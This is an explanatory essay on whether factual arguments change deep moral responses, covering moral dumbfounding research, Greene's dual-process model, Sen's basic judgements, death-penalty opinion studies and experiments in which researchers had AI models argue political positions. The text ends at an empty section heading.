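# Can facts change deep moral responses, and does it matter where moral intuitions come from?

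## The question and the terms it needs

People often give facts as reasons for their moral judgements, such as that an act injures someone or will lead to something worse. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much such facts influence the judgements. Some psychologists hold that the judgement usually comes first and the reasons afterwards, so a person who loses the reasons may well keep the judgement. Philosophers also ask whether people should trust a moral judgement less once they learn what produced it.

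The psychologist Jonathan Haidt opened *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) with a story that has become the standard case. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother who are both at college, are travelling through France together on their summer vacation. One night, when they have a beach cabin to themselves, they agree to have sex, because they expect to enjoy it and are curious what it would be like. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well, to be safe. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt then asks whether it was OK for them to do this.

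Most people answer at once that it was wrong, and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, until they remember the contraception. They say that the two will suffer emotionally, although the story has ruled that out. Many end up saying that they cannot explain it but just know that it is wrong, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. Haidt took these reactions from interviews he had published a year earlier in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). The interviewer played devil's advocate against anyone who condemned the siblings. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) cites figures from the study showing that 20% of the participants said the act was OK at the start, and 32% did by the end. So the arguments had some effect, though about two thirds of the participants still did not accept the act at the end. Royzman and his colleagues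 also doubt that the interviewer removed anyone's reasons. They argue that many readers do not believe such a night would leave a brother and sister unharmed, whatever the story stipulates.

### Four terms

A *moral intuition* is a moral judgement that comes to mind quickly, without conscious reasoning. For example, suppose a passenger sees a teenager slip a purse out of a sleeping woman's bag and immediately thinks "that's wrong". Haidt's definition adds that the judgement comes with a feeling for or against. He counts both intuition and reasoning as forms of cognition. Even a quick moral judgement can have years of reflection behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* compares it to the judgement of a chess master, who may see that a move is best before being able to explain why.

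A *deep moral response* is an intuition that is strong, charged with feeling, and stable when the reasons offered for it are removed. In 1993, Haidt, Koller and Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about acts such as cleaning one's toilet with the national flag. As Haidt recounts, most participants agreed that such acts hurt nobody but still usually called them wrong, and wrong everywhere. Someone who still feels strongly that using the flag this way is wrong, after granting that it harms nobody, has a deep moral response. However, the definition covers only the reasons the person has offered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a participant may think it disrespectful to use the flag as a rag, and that disrespect is wrong whether or not it harms anyone. That is an ordinary reason, and showing that the act is harmless does not undermine it.

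A *factual argument* is an attempt to change a moral judgement by changing a belief about how things are. A woman thinks badly of a colleague who parks in the disabled bay until somebody tells her that he has an artificial leg (again a constructed example). Her verdict changes immediately, though she has revised no moral principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* explains the mechanism with the example of a demolition crew. The chief is about to blow up an old factory when one of the crew shouts that the thermal monitor shows a heat signature inside, probably a person. The reading alone doesn't determine what the chief should do. That also requires what the encyclopedia calls a bridging premise, here something like "if pressing the trigger will kill an innocent person, do not press it". The chief already accepts that premise, as nearly everyone does,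 so the fact is enough to change the chief's judgement.

Factual arguments therefore depend on what the listener already believes about right and wrong. Reminding someone that Julie and Mark used two forms of contraception challenges her verdict only if it rests on the premise that it is wrong to risk conceiving a damaged child. Someone who reached the verdict for another reason, or for no reason she can name, can accept the reminder without having to change it.

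The *causal origin* of an intuition is whatever produced it, whether natural selection, a mental mechanism at work in the present, or upbringing and culture. Many people believe they owe more to their own family than to strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this belief may come partly from an evolved tendency to favour kin, like that of other animals. These causes can also combine, since an evolved tendency may have helped shape the "family first" customs that people then teach their children.

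A claim about what caused a moral intuition is a factual claim, so on a strict reading of the definition, an argument from origins is a factual argument. Other factual arguments use facts about the act, such as that Mark used a condom. An argument from origins uses a claim about the person judging the act, such as the claim that natural selection gave humans an aversion to sex with their siblings.

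### What a change of mind can consist of

"She changed her mind about it" can mean at least three things: that her stated judgement changed, that her feelings changed, or that her behaviour changed. These changes don't always happen together. For example, a hypothetical man grew up believing that cremation wrongs the dead. He hears the arguments against this belief, finds no objection to them, and tells anyone who asks that cremation is perfectly acceptable. The thought of it still makes him flinch, and when his father dies, he pays for a burial. His stated judgement has changed, but his feeling has not, and he has acted in line with the feeling.

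Haidt calls part of this pattern a "dual attitude", a term he borrows from Timothy Wilson and colleagues. He writes that when a reasoned judgement conflicts with a strong intuition, a person usually ends up with both. She may state the reasoned judgement aloud, but the intuitive one persists. He also argues that moral action is more closely tied to moral emotion than to moral reasoning. If he is right, the man's choice of a burial is unsurprising. Social pressure can have a similar effect, because people sometimes conform outwardly to a group while privately keeping their earlier views.

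This matters for interpreting experiments because most studies of moral persuasion ask people for a verdict or a rating. A change in their answers is a change in stated judgement, and the feeling may or may not have changed with it. The change also may not last. Haidt cites work by Wilson and others in which merely having to look for the reasons behind an attitude changed the attitude for a while.

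### Two models of moral judgement

Haidt's *social intuitionist model* puts intuition first. A person judges an event intuitively and starts reasoning afterwards if somebody asks for a justification. She then reasons like a lawyer defending a client, rather than like the judge weighing evidence that older theories described. The model is social because other people influence a person's judgements. On Haidt's account, arguments sometimes change minds, but they do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener, and their logical force has little to do with it. A person can also be moved simply by knowing that friends condemn something. Private reasoning plays a smaller part. People occasionally reason their way past an intuition, mainly when it is weak and they have attention to spare. More often, perhaps, they imagine themselves in somebody else's place, and a second intuition arises to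 compete with the first. The model predicts that when two people start from strong and opposed intuitions, as over abortion, argument will do little and may push them further apart. Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative to the rationalist theories of his day, not as established fact. He also insisted that it describes how people judge and implies nothing about how they ought to judge.

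The philosopher and neuroscientist Joshua Greene gives controlled reasoning a larger role. His *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) sets out a *dual-process model*, in which a fast emotional response competes with slower, more flexible reasoning that weighs costs against benefits. The emotional response works like an alarm, and the thought of hurting someone at close quarters sets it off. His clearest example is a wartime dilemma. You and other villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers in a basement when your baby begins to cry, and you cover its mouth. If you take your hand away, the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby; if you keep it there, the baby will smother. Nearly everyone takes a long time to answer, and the answers differ. Greene thinks everyone has the alarm response against killing the child, but in some people cost-benefit reasoning overrides it. When he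 and his colleagues asked instead about a teenage girl who considers killing her unwanted newborn, participants quickly and unanimously said it was wrong, because the reasons for killing were too weak to compete with the alarm. Greene links the alarm to deontology, which emphasises rights and duties and forbids some acts even when they would do good on balance, and the weighing to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone. He bases the model on brain imaging and reaction times. His *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with efficient but inflexible automatic settings and a flexible but inefficient manual mode.

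Haidt's and Greene's models differ less on whether facts can change a response than their emphases suggest. In the basement case, the decisive consideration is the fact that the baby will die either way, and Greene's model explains how that fact can change a verdict. But reasoning can override the alarm without switching it off. The villager who concludes that she may smother the child presumably still feels horror at it, which is very close to Haidt's dual attitude. Haidt and Greene disagree about how often reasoning overrides intuition, and in whom. Haidt thinks it rarely does so outside special groups such as philosophers, and his account covers every kind of moral judgement. Greene expects it wherever the case for the uncomfortable answer is strong enough.

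### The thesis in four claims

Ideas like these suggest a thesis about moral change. It is easy to accept or reject whole, and it is really four claims:

1. Facts about an act seldom move people's deep moral responses to it.
2. Emotional arousal and motivated reasoning explain why. (Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach or keep a certain conclusion.)
3. Facts about the origin of a response do better.
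4. AI systems that learn human values should therefore take the origins of those values into account.

The claims can fail separately. Even if facts about acts seldom move deep responses, arousal and motivated reasoning might have little to do with it. People may instead disbelieve the facts, as Royzman and colleagues think readers of the Julie and Mark story do, or the facts may bear on a premise that the judgement didn't depend on, as with the flag.

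The claim that facts about origins do better is ambiguous. It could mean that an intuition's origin can be a good reason to revise it, which is a claim about justification that philosophical argument has to settle. It could also mean that people who learn an intuition's origin do revise it, which is a claim about psychology that only experiments can settle.

An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the origin of a belief and its justification need separate treatment. Someone thinks it is wrong to tease dogs with treats they won't get. She may believe this because her childhood dog bit her when she wouldn't share a sandwich. If the belief is justified, it is because the teasing makes dogs suffer. She could therefore learn that the bite caused her belief and still reasonably keep it.

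In other cases, the two readings give different answers. Philosophers widely regard the belief that interracial marriage is wrong as a product of racial prejudice, with the arguments for it added later. A man who holds that belief and hears this explanation has an excellent reason to give up the belief, but he may keep it anyway. The opposite happens in a hypothetical case where a student hears that her objection to child labour is only a relic of Victorian sentiment, feels foolish, and drops the objection. The claim about its origin changed her view without giving her a good reason to change it.

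Writers on the subject sometimes shift from one reading to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who learns that evolution has biased her towards her own group can take this into account, decide that the favouritism is unwarranted and adopt a more egalitarian view. No doubt she can, but Haidt's model gives some grounds for pessimism about how often people do. On that model, an argument about origins, like any other argument, would have to trigger a new intuition in order to persuade. Greene's model leaves more room for such a change, because knowing where an emotional response came from might give controlled reasoning grounds to override it. Greene's own argument is about justification. He argues that if emotion drives deontological judgements, this may cast doubt on deontology as a theory of what people ought to do.

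The fourth claim is ambiguous in the same way. Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what to aim at from evidence about what people value. Suppose that a dubious origin is a good reason to discount an intuition, but that most people keep the intuition after learning of its origin. A system that discounted it would be acting against what those people still say they value, because of an argument that did not persuade them. If people readily abandon intuitions when they hear any plausible story about where they came from, a system that learned from their revised answers would also learn their mistakes.

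## Moral judgements that depend on facts and those that do not

As in the case of the demolition chief, a fact can change a moral judgement only with the help of a principle, which people often leave unstated. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, gives the example of someone who says that people ought to exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. This argument also needs the principle that people ought to exterminate anything that spreads disease. If the speaker learns that cockroaches carry no diseases, the argument fails, but the speaker may not change their mind. Smyth suspects that such judgements usually come from disgust, and that people mention disease to justify them afterwards.

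### Basic and non-basic judgements

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgements* (1967), and again in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proposed a test for whether a judgement depends on facts. A value judgement is *basic* for a person if she would keep it under all conceivable factual circumstances, and *non-basic* otherwise. The test is to describe various circumstances to her and ask whether she would still make the judgement. In one of Sen's examples, someone judges that a rise in national income makes a country better off. If he would no longer think so in a case where the poor had become much poorer, his judgement is non-basic, and presumably he cares about how people live and takes national income as a sign of it.

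Sen asked how far people can argue rationally about values. Lionel Robbins, an earlier economist, had held that argument can do little once people disagree about ends. Sen thought this conclusion was hasty, because facts are relevant to any non-basic judgement, and people often can't tell in advance whether a disputed judgement is basic.

The test can prove a judgement non-basic by finding one circumstance in which its holder would give it up, but it can hardly prove a judgement basic, because she might give it up in a circumstance she has not yet considered. A pacifist who says that killing is always wrong might hold firm through questions about self-defence and tyrants, then hesitate over a dying soldier who begs a comrade to shoot him. In practice, calling a judgement basic means that nobody has yet found a fact that would change it. The holder may also be wrong about how she would react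 to circumstances she has only imagined.

A deep moral response therefore need not be basic. A response is deep if it persists when its holder loses the reasons she has offered for it, but to be basic it would have to persist whatever she learned. Somebody who still condemns Julie and Mark each time she is reminded that they used contraception might immediately change her mind if she heard that a hospital had swapped Julie at birth and that the two had met only that summer. Her judgement of what they did depends on at least one fact, that they are brother and sister. If anything here is basic for her, it is the principle that siblings should never have sex.

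### A worked example

Many judgements probably rest partly on beliefs about harm and partly on something else. A simple formula with invented numbers illustrates what happens to such a judgement when the facts change:

condemnation = h × (probability of harm) + c

The probability of harm is how likely the person thinks the act is to hurt somebody. h is the weight she gives to harm, and c is how strongly she would condemn the act if she were certain it hurt nobody. Suppose Ana and Boris hear about the same act and both put the probability of harm at 0.6. Good evidence then persuades them both that it is 0.1.

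| | h | c | Condemnation at 0.6 | Condemnation at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 10 | 58 | 18 |
| Boris | 10 | 80 | 86 | 81 |

Ana's condemnation falls by 40 points and Boris's by 5. Boris accepted the same evidence and lowered his estimate of the harm just as far, so he is no more stubborn than Ana. Harm accounts for very little of his condemnation. He might still have named harm if asked why he condemned the act, since it played some part and most people readily accept it as a reason.

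The 80 points that Boris keeps may not be basic. They don't vary with his beliefs about harm, but they could depend on another belief, such as that the act broke a promise. Evidence that nobody had made a promise might then reduce them.

An unchanged rating is also hard to interpret. If Ana had distrusted the evidence and kept her estimate at 0.6, her condemnation would have stayed at 58. An experimenter who looked only at her ratings might have concluded that harm hardly mattered to her. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter has to ask her what she believes after hearing the evidence.

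### How many people are dumbfounded

For the original dumbfounding study, Björklund and colleagues interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The students judged the siblings Julie and Mark, and a woman who cooks and eats a piece of flesh from a human cadaver. In a non-moral task, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach into a drink and invited the students to taste it. When anyone objected to what the siblings did, the interviewer repeated that nobody had come to harm and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong.

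At the end of the study, 68% of students still did not accept the siblings' act, and Royzman and colleagues take this figure as the implied rate of dumbfounding. It is an upper limit, because some of those students may still have had reasons. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that some students who ran out of arguments were puzzled and a little flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and said with complete composure that it was just wrong. McHugh (2018) points out that the study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, although for years it was the only direct test of dumbfounding.

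In terms of the formula, the interviewer's reminders should have reduced the probability of harm to zero. To check whether people believe the story, Royzman and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret, rating this 83 on average. They gave only 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Every student rated at least one part of the story at 40 or below.

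Royzman and colleagues then interviewed another 28 students, much as the original researchers had done, to test whether an interviewer could talk people out of these doubts. Of these students, 21 condemned the act, and none of the 19 who heard the counter-argument changed their verdict. But the average number of harm-related reasons they picked from a list fell from about 2 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Under the original criteria, these 15 would have counted as dumbfounded. Yet at the end, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

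Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who had no reason for their verdict. They gave 53 students a series of questionnaires over six weeks, and 36 condemned the siblings. The researchers set aside anyone who doubted that the act was harmless and anyone who agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody suffers, because either view would give them a reason. This left 14 students, of whom four condemned the act. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, and another gave up her view that only harmful acts are wrong. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. Only the fourth kept his verdict and could not reconcile it with his other answers, so the rate of dumbfounding was 1 in 53, or about 2%.

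The other answers are at least as informative as that one man's. Of the 14 students who had neither reason, 29% condemned the siblings, compared with 82% of the other 39. So the students' verdicts largely matched their beliefs about harm and norms. Disgust also predicted condemnation, but not significantly once the researchers controlled for whether a student believed the siblings' relationship would survive.

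These results don't establish that the students' beliefs about harm caused their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues accept that verdicts may also influence beliefs, since other psychologists have found that people who judge an act wrong tend to infer that it does harm. If that happened here, the students sincerely believed the act was harmful because they condemned it, and they might still have condemned it after being persuaded that it did no harm.

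Royzman and colleagues asked the students who objected on principle why breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong, and about 71% appealed to its bad consequences in general. These students look at first like Boris, with a large c, but many seem to hold even this principle because of a belief about what happens when people break norms. If they would give up the principle on losing that belief, it is non-basic.

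### Risk without harm

Someone can believe that the night did no harm and still object to it because it risked harm. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have killed somebody. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that many people judge Julie and Mark in the same way. The siblings couldn't know beforehand that the night would turn out well. If the probability in the formula stands for the risk they took, learning that it did turn out well does little to reduce that probability.

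Stanley and colleagues tested this online with softened versions of the stories, in which Julie and Mark are first cousins. Among 238 participants, those who thought harm more likely also judged the act more wrong. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the woman who eats human flesh, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. But among another 205 participants, judgements of the cousins correlated more strongly with disgust, at 0.80, than with perceived risk, at 0.61. People who saw more risk also tended to feel more disgust, so it is hard to tell from these figures which of the two matters. The researchers found much the same pattern with 200 people and four other taboo violations.

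They then ran an experiment with 636 people. Half read about three ways the act could have caused harm, and half read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people who read about possible harms judged the cousins' act more wrong, at an average of 5.04 against 4.57. For the woman who eats human flesh, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11. Drawing attention to possible harm therefore increased condemnation, though by less than half a point. The reminders may also have made readers feel more disgusted. The experiment only tested whether more attention to harm raises condemnation, so people who came to see less risk might still condemn the act just as strongly. Stanley and colleagues didn't measure how many people were dumbfounded, so their experiments suggest a reason participants might have had but don't show how many had none.

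### Agreeing with a reason and relying on it

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have defended dumbfounding against these criticisms. They first tried to measure it more carefully in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017). When an interviewer challenged people's judgements of four scenarios, 17% admitted to having no reason for them. In a computer task with no interviewer to please, the figures were 20% for college students and 16% for online workers, so social pressure alone can't easily explain the admissions.

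McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), then objected to how Royzman had excluded participants. They argued that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a person's judgement is based on it. In their example, John suggests a swim and Pat declines because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded anyway, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees that the crowd is a reason, but it had nothing to do with his decision. Similarly, a participant who doubts that Julie and Mark escaped harm may have condemned them for some other reason, or for none.

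McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had both agreed with a reason and mentioned it themselves when explaining their verdict. In two of the three samples, they also tried counting harm as someone's reason only if she applied it consistently, for example by also condemning boxing and contact sports. After reading counter-arguments, participants chose between saying that the act wasn't wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, and that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The researchers counted those who couldn't think of a reason as dumbfounded.

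| Participants | Dumbfounded, with nobody excluded | Excluding people who agreed with a reason | Excluding people who agreed with a reason and mentioned it | Also requiring consistency about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | not tested |
| 111 | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| 502 | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

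McHugh and colleagues have good evidence that people's agreement with a reason is a poor guide to whether their moral judgement depends on it. In the largest sample, 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act had still agreed with one of the reasons for condemning it.

Their own requirements are too strict in places. As Stanley and colleagues note, a person can have a reason without being able to put it into words. The consistency requirement is harder to defend. Someone may reasonably think both that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship for a night's fun and that boxers may risk injury in a sport they have chosen. Only one participant in the sample of 111 applied the harm principle consistently, and it would be odd to conclude from this that harm mattered to nobody else.

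The two teams' figures differ less than their conclusions do. With Royzman's exclusions, nine of the 502 people in McHugh's largest sample were dumbfounded. That is 1.8% of everyone who took part, almost the same as Royzman's 1 in 53, and 11% of the 84 people who remained after the exclusions. With nobody excluded, the figure is 18%, or 27% if one adds the 50 people who offered only a statement such as "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest". Even 27% is far below 68%. Dumbfounding seems to be real but to affect a minority.

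However, very few people changed their verdict. In the sample of 502, 379 judged the siblings' act wrong before the counter-arguments and 357 did afterwards. Many of them never accepted that the act was harmless, so the result doesn't show that their condemnation is basic.

### Is moral disagreement mostly ignorance of facts?

Some moral realists are much more hopeful about what facts can do. Realists hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion and that people can discover them. They therefore have to explain why whole societies have been wrong about important moral questions, such as slavery. A popular answer is that these societies' moral errors followed from mistakes about non-moral matters. Smyth calls this the non-moral ignorance explanation. He quotes a strong version from Richard Boyd, who wrote in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all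 disagreement about the moral issues of ordinary life. David Brink and Russ Shafer-Landau claim only that it would remove a good deal of this disagreement. In Sen's terms, these philosophers think that many disputed moral judgements are non-basic.

Ralph Wedgwood applies the explanation to Aristotle, who defended some forms of slavery. According to Wedgwood, Aristotle did so because he believed non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their own interest. On this view, Aristotle was wrong about the minds of non-Greeks, and his principles might have led him to condemn slavery if he had known the facts.

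Smyth thinks that such explanations almost always fail for the disagreements that matter most. One problem is that a belief that looks factual can really be moral. Both sides in the abortion debate agree that it is seriously wrong to kill a person, but that doesn't make their disagreement factual, because people's moral views already influence whom they count as a person. Smyth argues that the same is true when bigots call other people subhuman. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was addressing Jews and reproaching them for denying the Son of God, so he can hardly have thought that they lacked human intelligence. The factual belief behind his contempt, that Jews denied the divinity of Jesus, was true, so correcting his facts would not have helped.

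Smyth's other objection is that people often adopt factual beliefs to justify a verdict they have already reached. The man who hates cockroaches would probably go on hating them if he learned that they were clean, and Smyth expects the same of most people who argue about the death penalty in terms of deterrence. In a rough calculation based on Haidt's model, he supposes that intuition explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual beliefs explain the other 25%. If two people disagree, the chance that their moral beliefs both rest on facts is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The chance that both rest on intuition is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%.

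The calculation is weak evidence, and Smyth himself calls it simplistic. It assumes the 75% figure, and multiplying the two probabilities treats the two people's beliefs as independent, which is doubtful when they are arguing about the same question. In the remaining 38% of cases, one of the two moral beliefs rests on facts, so correcting a factual error could still sometimes end the disagreement.

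Smyth's reliance on Haidt is a more serious weakness. He writes that people often keep their moral beliefs even when they are convinced that the facts they cited are false. The interviews about Julie and Mark don't show this, because most of Royzman's participants were never convinced that their facts were false. Their disagreement with someone who accepts the siblings' act may be largely about how such an act affects a brother and sister, the kind of disagreement Boyd and Brink have in mind.

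But Smyth could reply that the participants expected harm because they already condemned the act. Similarly, Aristotle may have believed that non-Greeks were inferior because he lived among people who enslaved them, and Smyth complains that Wedgwood gives no evidence that the belief came first. With people alive today, researchers can test this more directly by changing the factual belief, checking that it has changed, and seeing whether the moral judgement changes too.

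## What factual information has done to strongly held moral views

### Marshall's prediction about the death penalty

Researchers have often tried this kind of test on opinions about the death penalty, an idea they took from Justice Thurgood Marshall. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the death sentences before it as cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* explains that Marshall, who was in the majority, treated public opinion as a direct indicator of the "evolving standards of decency" that the Court uses in applying the amendment. But he did not think polls were a good guide to those standards, because he believed most Americans knew very little about the death penalty. If they were fully informed, he wrote, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable".

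He made an exception for people who support the death penalty mainly as retribution, because they think murderers deserve to die. He expected that information would not change their minds. The exception makes sense, because learning that executions prevent no murders gives these supporters no reason to reconsider. Even so, their view may not be basic in Sen's sense. It presumably depends on the belief that the people executed are guilty, so evidence of wrongful convictions could still matter to them.

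The exception also makes the prediction hard to disprove. If a supporter hears the facts and doesn't change her mind, a defender of Marshall can always say she must have been a retributivist. To avoid this, researchers have to ask people for their reasons before giving them any information.

Marshall kept to his view when events seemed to go against it. After *Furman*, legislatures passed new death penalty laws, including a federal law on air piracy that results in death. In his dissent in *Gregg v Georgia*, four years after *Furman*, Marshall admitted that these laws had a significant bearing on what Americans found morally acceptable. He denied that they were conclusive, because he held that only the opinion of informed citizens mattered and that most citizens were still uninformed.

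### Courses on the death penalty

Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, tested Marshall's hypothesis in the same year as *Gregg*. Many later researchers, including the criminologist Robert Bohm in several studies, used college courses, which can give people far more information than a survey can. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, found at least qualified support for everything Marshall had predicted. Their participants knew little about the death penalty beforehand. To the extent that participants supported it as retribution, what they learned had little effect on their opinions.

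In *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion* (1993), Bohm, Vogel and Maisto then checked whether the changes lasted. They sent questionnaires to all 120 students who had completed a month-long class on the death penalty, about two and three years after it ended, and 88% replied. The class had included a textbook, lectures, a guest speaker, videos and discussion. The students' general opinions had changed significantly during the class, but they later moved back toward where they had started.

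The students' opinions may have rebounded because they forgot what they had learned, in which case their opinions could have depended on the facts all along. Or they may have remembered the facts and returned to their old opinions anyway, perhaps because friends and politicians kept repeating the case for executions. Some may also have told the instructor what they thought he wanted to hear while the class lasted. Only the second explanation would show that the students' opinions resisted facts they still believed, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the change in opinion alone.

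Cochran and Chamlin (2005), in *Can Information Change Public Opinion*, measured both knowledge and opinion among students in a six-week course with 42 hours of class. Before the course, supporters of the death penalty were somewhat less informed than opponents. Students who learned more tended to change their attitudes in the direction Marshall had predicted. This link between learning and attitude change is better evidence than a change in opinion alone, but it doesn't prove that learning caused the change. Students who were already having doubts may have studied harder.

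Retributive views seem to be more stable. In *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014) found that knowledge about the death penalty did not change participants' initial retributive positions.

The results of one experiment went against the Marshall hypothesis. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), researchers gave each of 187 undergraduates information either supporting or opposing the death penalty. Students who had opposed the death penalty became significantly less opposed, while those who had favoured it did not change significantly. This may be partly because people judge evidence against their own side more harshly, but then the opponents should have resisted too. Being "informed" can also mean different things, because the facts about deterrence, cost, wrongful convictions and the crimes themselves don't all support the same side.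 A course may therefore change students' opinions partly because of which facts the instructor chose.

### Supposing that executions do not deter

Another approach is to ask people to imagine that a fact is different, which is how Sen proposed to find out whether a judgement is basic. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of Northern California about the death penalty and the information behind their opinions. They asked the 58.8% who favoured it to suppose that it did not deter murder. Gallup asked Americans a similar question in a 1991 poll, in which 76% initially favoured the death penalty. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that new evidence showed it did not lower the murder rate, support fell to 52%.

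Deterrence therefore seems to matter to a sizeable minority of supporters, while most would keep their view without it. But nobody in these surveys had to give up a factual belief, and people can be wrong in either direction about what they would think if they did. One supporter might call deterrence irrelevant because she wants to sound principled, then waver when she reads the evidence. Another might readily agree that he would change his mind if executions did not deter, because he is sure they do.

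Trends in public opinion also suggest that deterrence was not the main reason most people supported the death penalty. According to the University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995), 47% of Americans favoured it in 1966 and nearly three quarters did by the mid-1990s. Over the same period, fewer people believed that it deterred crime. The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, who studied these trends with the law professor Samuel Gross, found that retribution was by far the most common reason people gave for supporting it. However, the trends describe the whole population, not the same individuals over time. Other factual beliefs, such as that crime was rising, could have increased support even as belief in deterrence fell.

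Information can shift what people say about the death penalty, particularly if they don't support it as retribution. The best evidence on whether such shifts last comes from Bohm's follow-up, which found that they didn't. The death penalty research therefore fits neither the view that facts are useless nor Marshall's hope that they would be enough.

### Short conversations full of facts

A course gives every student the same facts, whether or not they bear on that student's reasons, whereas a conversation can respond to what the person has just said. Since 2024, researchers have been able to run very large numbers of these conversations using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

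*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these projects, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for that opinion, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

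The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told to provide a lot of facts and evidence moved people the most, by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Psychologists had thought it promising to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing, but both strategies did worse than just telling the models to be persuasive.

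Hackenburg and his team then counted the checkable claims in these conversations. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and they estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested. The conversations also shifted people's views more than a 200-word message written by the same model did, by 41% for one model and 52% for another.

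It is easy to read too much into a shift of 10 points, because someone who rates a policy at 35 and then at 45 is still against it. But the average can also hide larger changes. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved people by 15.9 points overall, and moved those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points.

### Were these moral convictions?

The people in these experiments were discussing politics, and many political opinions are not deep moral responses. Psychologists use *moral conviction* for an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convention. Two people can oppose a new road, one because she thinks it will cost too much and the other because he thinks it is wrong to destroy an ancient wood. Only the second has a moral conviction, though both may rate their opposition the same on a scale from 0 to 100.

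Hackenburg's team chose issues to cover many policy areas, including healthcare, transport, housing, tax and immigration. For the first set of ten, they also looked for moderate public support, so that opinion had room to move in either direction. People can still feel strongly on both sides of an issue with moderate support, as they do about abortion. But the team did not set out to choose issues on which people had moral convictions, and the averages combine people who cared a great deal with people who had hardly thought about the subject. The averages are evidence about political opinions in general, and do not show how a committed opponent of abortion or someone who supports executions as retribution would respond.

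The way the follow-up project selected its issues probably made persuasion easier. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose which positions to use by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. They were also paid for about eight hours of research and earned more when they did better relative to the AI. All groups communicated by text with people who did not know whether their partner was human.

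| Persuaders | Number of people | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems, in the first two experiments | | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. So opponents often changed sides within about 15 minutes, at least on questions that good debaters considered winnable.

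### What the facts contributed

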